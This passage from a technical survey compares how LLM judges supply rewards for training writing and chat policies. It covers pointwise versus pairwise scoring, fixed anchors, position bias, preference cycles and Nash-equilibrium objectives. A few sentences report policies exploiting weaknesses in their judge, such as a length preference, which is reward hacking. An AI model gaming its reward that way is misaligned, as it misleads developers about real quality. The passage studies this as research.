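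After training on about 21,000 pairs, the 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 77.2 on four benchmarks, up from 73.8. The best pairwise judge in the comparison reached 81.8. Averaging eight scores per response brought IRPM to 81.4 and cut the share of tied benchmark pairs from 8.2% with a single score to 0.47%. Ties may be more frequent among responses from a single policy.

Scoring each of eight responses eight times takes 64 calls, more than twice the 28 needed to compare all pairs in one order, although each call contains only one response instead of two. Scoring each response once takes eight calls, one more than comparing the other seven with a pivot, but the judge reads eight texts instead of 14.

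Song and colleagues also trained policies with IRPM, but on questions with known answers. When IRPM scored each response once, making eight calls per prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro rose from 47.9% to 54.0%. This was better than with RRM, a pairwise judge that compared each response with four others and so made 32 calls. With four scores per response, IRPM raised accuracy to 56.6% and passed RM-R1, another pairwise judge, but it then also made 32 calls.

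Judging took 210 seconds per step with IRPM and 560 with RM-R1. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train as a judge but saved 61 hours of policy training, a net saving of 39 hours. The experiment supports using pointwise scoring to save time, but it doesn't show whether the judge could tell eight similar essays apart.

They also point out that no one had measured how much is lost by using a single pivot, as Writing-Zero does. Two months later, Aggarwal and colleagues published a test that gives a first estimate for chat and short creative writing.

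### What other developers chose

Other technical reports usually treat writing as part of a broader category of open-ended or preference tasks.

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), on the Ling 2.0 models, describes a "Group Arena Reward" for such tasks. The judge compares the policy's responses in a round robin, as Pref-GRPO does for images, and the combined results become the rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) instead uses double elimination, a knockout scheme that ArenaRL also tested.

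*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a fixed reference. The judge estimates how likely the response is to beat it, and the trainer converts this into a win rate with the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge's confidence score includes a length penalty, and a response with invented citations gets no reward. Unlike GRPO, the training algorithm uses a second network to predict rewards. A fixed reference suits this algorithm because a response's reward doesn't depend on the other responses in its group.

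The same developers use no comparisons for research reports. A judge marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle mark often conflicted with experts' preferences, so the developers convert all three marks into binary rewards. *QUEST* began with similar marks but added a reference report instead of converting them.

*CARE-RL* (2026) likewise scores open-ended responses one at a time. Its judge writes a scoring scheme for each prompt and stores it, then applies it to every response in the group. *Open Rubric System* instead writes new criteria for every pair.

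NVIDIA has since changed its design. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) follows Nano's approach but uses the preference judge throughout the main reinforcement learning stage as well as in a separate stage at the end. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the judge, especially when the judge was smaller or less capable, so the developers built a new judge from Ultra.

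*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) replaces the circle with a fixed reference response. The judge compares every response with a stored one from Gemma 4 31B-it, a strong open model, and the reward is the average of the scores on separate criteria. This training produces a specialised teacher for chat, which the developers later distil into Nemotron 3.5 Super.

| Model or method | Compared with | Judgments for n responses |
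|---|---|---|
| *Every Activation Boosted* | All other responses | n(n − 1)/2 |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Two neighbours in a circle | n |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Fixed reference | n |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | All other responses | n(n − 1)/2 |
| *CARE-RL* | Nothing | n |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Fixed reference | n |

(The table counts each pair once.)

A circle and a fixed anchor need the same number of comparisons, so the number of comparisons does not explain NVIDIA's latest change. With a fixed anchor, the average reward can show progress, and graded scores can still separate responses that all beat the anchor. The developers give no reason for the change and no results for the circle under the same conditions. They also kept a small penalty on the length of the reasoning, so the fixed anchor did not remove the need for a length correction.

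## Position bias, intransitivity and the choice of anchor: what tests of judges show

NVIDIA's developers moved from a circle of comparisons to a fixed reference without publishing a test comparing the two. Such tests are rare because each needs at least two training runs. Testing the judge alone takes much less compute. Researchers can show it the same two texts in both orders, look for cycles in its verdicts, or rank the same models against many baselines. These tests don't involve training a policy, but they show how much a verdict depends on something other than the quality of the text.

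### How often the order decides the verdict

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers, and DevBench, a benchmark of software development tasks. They paired each model's answer with a baseline answer and showed the judges every pair in both orders. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most consistent, choosing the same answer both times in 82% of pairs. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 57% of pairs on MT-Bench and 23% on DevBench.

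Random variation does not explain these reversals. When Shi and colleagues repeated a question without changing the order, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their most common verdict at least 95% of the time.

Later tests cover newer judges and other texts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and, for 16 of them, swapped the order of the answers on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench. In JudgeBench, one answer in each pair is objectively correct. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small open models on the same two benchmarks. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) covers several languages, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines whether judges favour models from their own family.

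| Test | Texts | Pairs whose verdict changes with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | MT-Bench | 18% to 43%, depending on the judge |
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench | 9% (median judge) |
| Norman and colleagues | JudgeBench | 17% (median judge) |
| Shaik and colleagues | MT-Bench | 17% to 38% |
| Shaik and colleagues | JudgeBench | 32% to 50% |
| *PRIMEAPE* | Multilingual answers | 35% (average) |
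| *Who Judges Matters* | Answers from several model families | 55% (all judges together) |

Position bias varies widely between judges. Norman and colleagues also measured how far the first text's share of wins on MT-Bench was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with a median of 4.5. The example judge used throughout these calculations, which picks the first of two equal texts 60% of the time, would therefore be more biased than most of those tested. But the measured shares include pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and the researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning.

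Qwen 3 8B also had the highest agreement with itself when asked the same question again, so repeating a comparison in the same order cannot reveal position bias.

A judge with little position bias on one task may have much more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. On summaries, however, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs on which the model's verdict depended on the order, and in 794 of them the model chose the second summary in both orders. Position bias also varies by criterion. In *PRIMEAPE*, the advantage of the first position was more than three times as large for relevance as for naturalness. In *FiRE* (2026), a study of translation, GPT-4o was consistent on 71.5% of pairs when judging fluency and 51.5% when judging style. A recipe that compares one criterion at a time, such as Rubric Curriculum RL, can therefore have a different position bias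 for each criterion.

### Closer texts, more reversals

Samples from one policy are usually more alike than answers from different models, so the effect of similarity matters especially in training. Shi and colleagues found that judges were least consistent when a model won about half of its comparisons with the baseline, and most consistent when it won nearly all or nearly none.

Part of this pattern follows from how they measure quality. They count a reversed verdict as half a win for each side, so a model whose verdicts all reverse gets a win rate of exactly 50% and appears as good as the baseline. Other evidence does not have this problem. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with similar scores on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, and GPT-4-Turbo changed its preferred answer in about 40% of the comparisons when the order of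 the answers was swapped. The share of contradictory verdicts in the *Open Rubric System* training run reached a similar level.

Length seems to matter much less. Shi and colleagues found only a very weak relationship between position bias and answer length, but they studied chat answers, which are far shorter than research reports.

Judges are less consistent when they see more texts at once. With three answers instead of two, the share of cases in which the same answer won in every order fell from 76% to 68% for GPT-4o and from 70% to 34% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the drop occurs because three orders have to agree instead of two. Still, the results are a reason to check the judge carefully before giving it sets of four, the size used in one version of Tournament-GRPO.

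### What position bias does to each design

Suppose the judge picks the first of two equally good texts with probability 0.5 + b. If an anchor or pivot always comes first, as the reference does in Writing-RL, all samples have the same handicap, and GRPO removes most of it.

The handicap does make the average reward a misleading measure of progress, because a policy that has caught up with its anchor still appears to be losing. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) makes the same point about its own evaluation, where the reference answer always came first, so a position preference would not average out and could shift the win rates.

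In an all-pairs comparison, a fixed order treats the samples unequally. If the lower-numbered of eight samples always comes first, sample k is first in 8 − k matches and second in k − 1. When all eight are equally good, its expected win rate is

0.5 + b × (9 − 2k) / 7.

With b = 0.1, this falls in equal steps from 60% for the first sample to 40% for the last. This kind of imbalance may have affected Tournament-GRPO's all-pairs runs.

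This only adds noise if the numbering is arbitrary, because good and bad texts are then equally likely to come first. But it can push the policy in a particular direction if the numbering is related to the text. For example, if the trainer numbers the samples in the order in which the policy finishes them, short texts will usually come first, and a judge that favours the first position would reward brevity in every group.

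In the MT-Bench data studied in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while llama-13b mostly appeared first. The judges favoured the second position, so this imbalance affected the models' ratings.

In a knockout tournament, position bias in a single match can eliminate the better text. With b = 0.1, a text that would beat its opponent 73% of the time under an unbiased judge wins 80% of the time if it is shown first and 64% if it is shown second. If it loses in the first round, it is out, whereas an all-pairs comparison would give it six more matches.

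### Random order or both orders

Randomising the order requires no extra judgments and prevents the bias from consistently favouring any kind of text. Within one group, however, some samples still get the better position more often than others. Judging each pair in both orders gives every sample each position equally often, but doubles the number of judgments.

We can compare the options by treating position bias as a fixed bonus, on the Bradley–Terry quality scale, for the text in the favored position. The table shows how many judgments the trainer needs to detect a small difference in quality, relative to the number needed with an unbiased judge. It counts a pair judged in both orders as two judgments and assumes all errors are independent.

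| First of two equal texts wins | Anchor always in the same position | Both orders | Random order | All eight samples in a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| 69% | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.38 | 1.78 |
| 88% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 12 |

The second row uses Qwen 3 8B's position bias on MT-Bench. The bias in the third row is close to Gemma's in *Who Judges Matters*, where about 88% of Gemma's choices followed the first position.

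When position bias is mild, all the options work nearly as well as having no bias. When it is strong, random order wastes many judgments, and a fixed order among samples from the same group wastes even more. An anchor that always comes first does as well per judgment as judging in both orders, which supports Writing-RL's decision to use only one order.

The table probably makes judging in both orders look better than it is. The judge reads the same two texts twice and may repeat a mistake, so the second reading can add less information than a comparison with a new opponent.

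Recipes also need a rule for pairs on which the two orders give different verdicts. Rubric-ARM gives the sample half a win, ArenaRL picks the run with the larger winning margin, and *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), an evaluation of research ideas, marks the pair as unresolved. Shaik and colleagues provide some support for treating such pairs as ties. On JudgeBench, the verdict from the first order was correct only 47% to 51% of the time when the orders disagreed, which is no better than guessing, and 60% to 69% of the time when they agreed.

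A trainer might also save judgments by asking twice only when a reversal is likely. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict reversals from the judge's activations just before its first verdict. The classifier assigned a higher risk score to a pair that would reverse than to one that wouldn't 85% of the time for Qwen3-8B, but only 62% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B. They did not measure how many judgments this would save, and the method requires access to the judge's activations.

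### How common cycles are

Cycles can reflect real trade-offs between texts, but ordinary mistakes also produce them. Suppose three texts differ in quality and the judge picks the better one in each pair with probability p, independently. The three verdicts form a cycle with probability

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

The chance that a judge's preferences among three texts form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, is 25% for a judge that guesses, 16% for one that is right 80% of the time and 9% for one that is right 90% of the time. A group of eight samples contains 56 sets of three, so a judge with 80% accuracy produces about nine cycles per group even if quality follows a single scale. A cycle is therefore weak evidence that the texts involve a real trade-off.

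Measured rates of cycles vary widely. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These figures leave out sets of three in which the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle, so they can't be compared directly with the formula. Earlier research summarised in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) found more cycles with weaker judges. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) presents a method for training on AI feedback that treats cycles mainly as noise and filters them out, but the paper acknowledges that this can discard valid preferences when texts have different strengths.

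In the most detailed test, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers by 20 models to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, and they averaged its preferences. They then examined four sets of three models with different gaps in strength. The table shows the percentage of instructions on which the judge's preferences were inconsistent, first with near-even preferences counted as ties and then without ties.

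| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and large | 4.0 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Large and small | 6.0 | 1.2 | 22.5 | 0.2 |
| Small and large | 4.0 | 1.0 | 22.9 | 1.9 |
| Small and small | 8.4 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the rates that include ties, but their definition counts a judge as inconsistent if it prefers A to B and ties C with both. A consistent judge could easily do this if C's quality lies between the other two and the gaps are small. Without ties, the rates are at most 2.9%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo no longer looks clearly worse. It does look worse on a second measure, where the strength of its preferences deviates about twice as much from what the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

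GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were more inconsistent when the models it compared were close in strength. Most of this inconsistency appears to involve position bias. For the three closest models, preferences were inconsistent on 68 instructions when ties counted, and on 67 of those, changing the order of the responses changed at least one of the three verdicts. Judging each pair in both orders, instead of in one chosen at random, reduced the inconsistency by 17% to 44%.

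Asking GPT-4-Turbo to write out its reasoning made its verdict change less often with the order of the texts, but the number of cycles without ties rose from 23 to 47. Better consistency between the two orders therefore does not guarantee fewer cycles. This matters for training because many recipes use judges that reason before answering.

### Rankings that change with the baseline

Xu and colleagues found that cycles on individual instructions mostly disappeared when they averaged over all 805 instructions. When the judge compared each pair of responses in both orders, there was no cycle among the 20 models' overall win rates. When it judged each pair only once, in random order, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

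The overall win rates still did not fit a single scale perfectly. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

Using each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models held the same rank in all of them, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Xu and colleagues conclude that rankings with a fixed baseline are unreliable. But exact rank is a demanding test, because a small change in win rates can swap two models that are almost equally good. Such a swap changes two positions but does little harm to the ranking.

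Their remedy is to compare every pair of models and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results. They checked the resulting ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, using Kendall's correlation, the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, replacing the fixed baseline raised the correlation from 0.821 to 0.863. Of the 190 pairs formed by the 20 models, the number in the wrong order fell from 17 to 13. Without the correction, it fell from 35 to 30, so correcting for length improved the ranking much more than replacing the baseline did.

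All-pairs training already uses most of this remedy. When every text is compared with every other equally often, ranking the texts by Bradley–Terry score gives the same order as ranking them by number of wins. Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because it matches each new model with opponents of similar strength. Adding a model to a ranking of 20 requires five opponents instead of 20, and the resulting rankings agreed with human votes about as well as those from comparing all pairs.

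### Middling anchors rank models best

A fixed baseline, or anchor, remains popular because it needs fewer comparisons, so it helps to know which one to use. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2. Five judges each compared every pair of models on every prompt, for a total of about 866,000 comparisons. The researchers then checked how closely the ranking from each anchor matched the same judge's all-pairs ranking.

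The 22 models form 231 pairs. The table converts the reported correlations into the number of these pairs that an anchor orders differently from the all-pairs ranking.

| Judge | Best anchor | Average anchor | OpenAI's o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 11 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6 | 13 | 39 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5 | 15 | 27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4 | 11 | 21 |

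The strongest model, o3, was the worst anchor for all five judges. Weak anchors also tended to do badly, but less consistently. Llama 4 Maverick was among the worst with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge but above average with GPT-OSS 120B. In a smaller test with 11 models on AlpacaEval, the worst anchor was Falcon 40B, a much older and weaker model. Using it changed the order of 11 of the 55 pairs of models, compared with one pair for the best anchors.

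The likely reason is saturation, since no other model beat o3 on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative for two models if they receive different verdicts against the anchor. With o3 as the anchor, 45.5% of model pairs received different verdicts, compared with 61.1% for o3 Mini, the most informative anchor.

The figure for o3 would have been far lower without graded verdicts. The judges could call a win slight or clear, so two models that both lost to o3 could still receive different verdicts. With only wins and losses, the verdicts could have separated at most about 17% of the pairs, because every model would have received the same verdict on two thirds of the prompts. Partial credit in *QUEST* relies on the same effect.

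Uninformative comparisons also increase the number of prompts needed to tell two models apart. If one model is better than another in 55% of informative cases, a standard test needs 617 such cases to detect the difference. That requires about 1,010 prompts with the best anchor and 1,370 with o3, both more than the benchmark has. With 100 prompts, the size of DeepResearch Bench, a test based on wins and losses could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 65 to 35 or larger.

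This study uses all-pairs comparison as the standard, so the results cannot show that it ranks models more accurately than a good anchor. The study therefore also compares the rankings with human votes. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the all-pairs ranking correlated at 0.495 with the human ranking. Six of the 22 anchors did better, and the best reached 0.581. The o3 anchor was again the worst, at 0.324.

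Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are at most three models. When there is a natural baseline, such as an existing method that a new one should improve on, they recommend comparing against it. For ranking many models, they advise choosing a middling anchor, checking it on a small sample and reporting how informative it was. Ten prompts and three models were enough to estimate informativeness fairly well and to identify the worst anchors. Using several anchors also helped.

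### From ranking models to training a policy

An anchor is useful in training only if it separates the samples in a group, which corresponds directly to the anchor study's measure of informativeness. The study's advice to avoid very strong and very weak anchors should therefore apply to training too. That advice agrees with the Writing-RL test in which the strongest available references lowered the policy's score.

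The quick check also works for training. Beforehand, a developer could generate eight samples for each of ten prompts and compare each sample with five candidate anchors, a total of 400 judgments, to see which anchor separates the samples best. Repeating the check with saved copies of the policy would show when an anchor has become too weak.

But a middling anchor is much harder to find for one policy than for a group of models. The 22 models covered a wide range of ability, so some were always close to a middling anchor. Samples from a single policy are more alike, so even a moderately mismatched anchor can be better or worse than nearly all of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that the best anchor depends on the models being compared and has to change when they do, and in training, the policy changes at every update.

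The measured rates of position bias and cycles may also underestimate the rates in training, because judges have more trouble with similar texts. Rank changes among models, however, overstate the harm to training. A ranking is wrong if two models swap places, but a policy can still improve if the reward favours the better sample more often than not. Random errors average out over many prompts in training, much as they do in a benchmark.

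A judge's consistent preferences do not average out, and tests of judges are least informative about these. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between answer length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges, yet NVIDIA's developers still needed a length penalty when they trained against a judge. A policy in training can learn to exploit even a small preference, which a benchmark doesn't measure because the models in it don't change their answers to suit the judge. None of these studies tests whether a policy exploits such preferences more easily with a fixed anchor or with rival samples.

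## What each reward trains the policy to do

The two designs can train different policies even when the judge has no preferences that a policy could exploit, because they optimize different objectives. The difference is small when the judge's verdicts follow a single scale of quality, but it can be large when they form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

### The two objectives

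Let P(y beats y') be the probability that the judge prefers text y to text y'. With a fixed anchor a, the policy π maximizes

average of P(y beats a), over texts y from π.

This is an ordinary objective, which rises as the policy improves.

When a text is compared with rivals from the same group, its expected reward is its chance of beating a random text from the current policy, written P(y beats π). The average of this chance over the policy's own texts is always one half, however good they are.

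The update is still not zero. Suppose the policy writes a good text half the time and a bad one otherwise, and the good text beats the bad one 90% of the time. The good text then has an expected win rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, and the bad one has 0.30. GRPO makes the good text more likely and the bad one less likely. Once the policy writes the good text 80% of the time, the two win rates are 0.58 and 0.18, and their weighted average is again 0.50. The good text's reward has fallen because its opponents have improved, but it is still above average, so GRPO keeps making the good text more likely.

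With rival samples, each update trains the policy to beat its current version, and the updated policy then becomes the opponent. GRPO treats the opponent as fixed while computing each update.

### When quality follows a single scale

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a better text has a better chance against any opponent, and so a better average chance against any group of opponents. A fixed anchor and a group of rivals therefore rank texts identically in expectation and favour the same best text. The two rewards differ in how noisy they are and in how large a gap they put between two texts, which is why the policy learns little from an anchor it nearly always beats. If all the texts, including the anchor, are close in quality, the gaps are also nearly the same, because the win probability is then approximately 1/2 + d/4 for a quality difference of d.

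The spacing between quality scores can affect the outcome when the policy cannot freely choose which text to write. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three texts whose quality scores are 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A hypothetical cautious plan always produces the middle text, while an ambitious plan produces the best text a third of the time and the worst text otherwise. The ambitious plan has the higher average quality (0.73), but it loses slightly more than half of its comparisons with the cautious one.

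| Opponent | Cautious plan wins | Ambitious plan wins |
|---|---|---|
| Worst text as the anchor | 67% | 63% |
| Best text as the anchor | 18% | 23% |

A weak anchor therefore favours caution and a strong one favours risk, although both rank the three texts in the same order. An ordinary text will probably lose to a strong anchor anyway, so making it worse lowers its expected reward only slightly. If the policy is trained to write stories, a strong anchor could encourage bold attempts that often fail.

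The penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point also makes the spacing matter. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy against a fixed anchor gives each text a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting policy) × e^(P(y beats a)/β).

Vojnovic and Yun give the corresponding formula, with π in place of a, for a policy in equilibrium with itself. They also show that with two samples per group, GRPO's reward term matches this pairwise objective up to constants, even if the rewards are pointwise grades. The resulting policies can still differ, because GRPO's penalty behaves differently from the one in the formula.

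### A cycle of three styles

Now suppose the policy can write in three styles. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and two texts in the same style are evenly matched. This is a noisy version of rock–paper–scissors. The table shows each style's chance of winning against three opponents: a stored anchor in style B, a policy that writes 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, and a refreshed anchor from that policy. We assume the refreshed anchor is in the policy's most common style, A.

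| Style of the sample | Anchor in style B | Rivals from the policy | Refreshed anchor in style A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Training against the stored anchor teaches the policy to write only in style A, and its style then stops changing. Its win rate against the anchor is 70%, but it would lose 70% of comparisons with texts in style C, which training discouraged most. If the developer had stored an anchor in style C, the policy would have ended up writing in style B.

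Rivals from the group instead favour C, the rarest style, because it does well against the common style A. As C spreads, B becomes the best reply, and as B spreads, A becomes the best reply again. The policy may therefore cycle through the three styles. A refreshed anchor can cause the same cycle but pushes the policy harder, because the gap between the best and worst styles is 0.40 in this example, compared with 0.10 for rivals from the whole policy.

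Under a simple update rule, the policy moves away from an even mixture of the three styles. The rule multiplies each style's share by e^(ηr), where r is the style's win rate minus one half and η is the step size, and then divides all three shares by their sum. The three values of r add up to zero, so the multiplication leaves the product of the shares unchanged. The sum of the new shares is greater than 1 unless all the win rates are equal, so the division lowers the product at every step, taking it further from its maximum, which is at equal shares. With very small steps, the policy circles at almost the same distance from the even mixture, and with larger steps it spirals outward.

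Adding anchors in different styles can help. With one stored anchor in each style, all three styles win half of their comparisons, so the reward no longer favours any of them. But with two anchors in style B and one in style C, the reward favours A and B equally and discourages C, so the result still depends on which anchors the developer stored.

### A mixture that no alternative beats

For the three styles, an even mixture has a special property. Any text, in any style, wins exactly half of its comparisons with it. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build their method around such mixtures. They use the name minimax winner, and others call the same thing a von Neumann winner. It is the policy π that maximizes

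the smallest value of P(π beats π'), over all alternative policies π'.

A von Neumann winner always exists, and no alternative beats it more than half the time on average. If quality follows a single scale, the winner is the best policy on that scale.

The winner can be an uneven mixture of styles. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. A has the highest average win rate, but the von Neumann winner is 29% A, 14% B and 57% C. C has the largest share because it is the only style that beats A.

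Munos and colleagues reach the same objective by treating training as a game between two policies, each rewarded when the judge prefers its text to the other's. The von Neumann winner is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. They argue that this objective serves readers with different tastes better than a single score does.

In their example, there are three texts and three types of reader. The first type prefers text 2 to text 1, the second prefers text 1 to text 3, and the third prefers text 3 to text 2. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs, so their combined preferences form a cycle. If the first type makes up 30% of readers and the others 35% each, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores text 1 slightly higher than the others, and the policy trained on it writes only that text. The equilibrium is instead a mix of 35% text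 1, 35% text 2 and 30% text 3. A small change in the proportions of readers changes this mix slightly, but it can make the policy trained on the reward model switch completely to another text.

### What the guarantees require

Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy can find a von Neumann winner by playing against itself, with each sample's share of wins as its reward. Their result covers any no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does as well on average as the best fixed choice in hindsight. But the result applies to the average of the policies over the whole run, not to the last one. In the three-style cycle, the policy can keep shifting from style to style while its average over time approaches one third of each.

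One of their experiments shows this. The judge compares where a simulated walking robot ends each attempt. Each position loses to those a little further around a circle, so there is always a better one. During training, the robot keeps sweeping out full circles. Its positions are spread evenly on average, but any single saved copy of the policy goes to only part of the circle. In a simpler test with three options, the method finds the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while training with a reward model usually ends on a single option.

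Using the average policy for a language model would mean storing many copies of the model and choosing one at random for each request. The practical version of the algorithm instead keeps the copy that does best on validation data, and the theorem does not cover that choice.

To get a guarantee for the last policy, Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, compares each sample with a text from a mixture of the current policy and the starting policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty also ensures there is only one equilibrium. But the policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, which may be closer to the starting policy than the von Neumann winner is.

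| Method | What converges | Where it converges | What the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, Swamy and colleagues | Average of all policies | Von Neumann winner | Averaging |
| Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues | Last policy | Equilibrium of the penalized game | A penalty |
| COMAL | Last policy | Von Neumann winner | A special algorithm |

*COMAL* (2024) gives the guarantee developers would most want, that the last policy converges. Its policies beat those of every compared method at least 60.2% of the time with one language model and 56.8% with another. Swamy and colleagues point out that certain other update rules can also make the last policy converge. Ordinary GRPO with win rates is not in the table, and if the pairwise verdicts form cycles, none of these results guarantees that its last policy is close to a von Neumann winner.

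The guarantees can also be loose. Nash-MD's bound on the KL divergence between the equilibrium policy and the trained policy after T steps is 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty. In the summarization runs by Munos and colleagues, τ was 0.008 and training lasted 10,000 steps, so the bound is 12.5. A divergence that large would allow the trained policy to have almost stopped using one of three styles that are equally common at equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the policy is a table with a separate probability for every text, which no language model has.

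Cycles may matter little at first. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, study preferences that mostly follow a single scale, with a small part that doesn't. In their analysis, each step towards the equilibrium finds the best policy against the current opponent, so it could take many GRPO updates. The first step is approximately the same as ordinary training on each text's average win rate against the starting policy. The part that doesn't fit the scale enters at the second step, which already captures most of its effect. RRC's anchor-guided ranking resembles the first step if its anchors come from the starting policy.

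Clear cycles were rare in the tests of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, so the two designs may often lead to similar styles. A few cycles on individual prompts would not necessarily make the whole policy circle, because its styles would have to form the same cycle on many prompts.

### Self-play against a fixed opponent

Munos and colleagues also trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and varied the opponent. One policy played against itself and another against the starting model, which stayed fixed but wrote a new summary each time. Nash-MD trained policies against mixtures of the current policy and the starting model. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then compared the trained policies' summaries.

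The self-play policy won 78.9% of its comparisons with the policy trained against a fixed opponent, the starting model. It also beat the starting model more often, winning 98.3% of comparisons to the other policy's 94.3%. Intransitivity cannot explain the second result, because the other policy was trained to beat the starting model.

Munos and colleagues report the training judge's scores for each policy against the starting model, after subtracting the penalty. Training against the fixed opponent maximizes this same quantity, yet the self-play policy scored higher (0.981 versus 0.933). The fixed opponent therefore failed to provide a good enough learning signal before its objective could become a problem. Saturation is the likely reason, although Munos and colleagues suspect that the policy trained against this opponent overfitted to the training judge's preferences.

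The best policy was trained against a mixture of the current policy and the starting model, with a weight of 0.125 on the starting model. It beat the self-play policy 59.2% of the time. This suggests that training might benefit from combining recent and older opponents, but the evidence comes from one run per setting, without separate tuning for each method.

Three of the trained policies form a cycle in these tests, but each beats the next by only about one percentage point, which is within the 2.3-point margin of error. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about saturation than about cycles. A policy trained with an ordinary reward model did about as well as the self-play policy, winning 51.1% of the comparisons between them.

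### A general rule for rewards that depend on the group

Gao and colleagues study every reward that depends on which other samples are in the group. This includes win rates, and it also includes bonuses for writing something different from the other samples. For a text y in a group of K samples, they define two quantities:

- own(y) is the reward that y can expect for itself.
- ext(y) is the total reward that the other K − 1 samples can expect when y is in the group.

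If GRPO subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, its expected update favours texts with a high value of

own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1).

To raise the group's average reward, GRPO would have to use own(y) + ext(y) instead. The difference is harmless with pointwise grades, because y doesn't affect the other samples' grades, so ext(y) is constant. When y does affect them, GRPO discourages texts that raise the other samples' rewards and encourages texts that lower them.

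For win rates, the rewards in a group always add up to K/2, so ext(y) = K/2 − own(y). The expression then becomes

own(y) × K/(K − 1) − a constant.

The constant has no effect, so GRPO only rescales the win rates by K/(K − 1) and still favours exactly the texts that beat the current policy most often. The sum own(y) + ext(y) is constant, which confirms that no update can raise the average win rate.

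The factor is 1.14 in a group of eight and 1.07 in a group of 16. It arises because raising one sample's pointwise grade also raises the group's mean, which cancels part of the gain, whereas raising its win rate leaves the mean at one half. If the win rate is the only reward, the factor only changes the step size, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it. If a recipe adds a pointwise reward, such as one for correct formatting, the win rate has slightly more weight than its coefficient indicates. Gao and colleagues classify Pref-GRPO's win rate as "harmless alone".

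They also prove that GRPO's update for win rates is generally not the gradient of any objective. This is why a policy can circle, since a policy that always improves the same objective cannot return to where it started. But if quality follows a single scale, the policy need not circle, because the best text beats every mixture of the others.

### Why diversity bonuses fail

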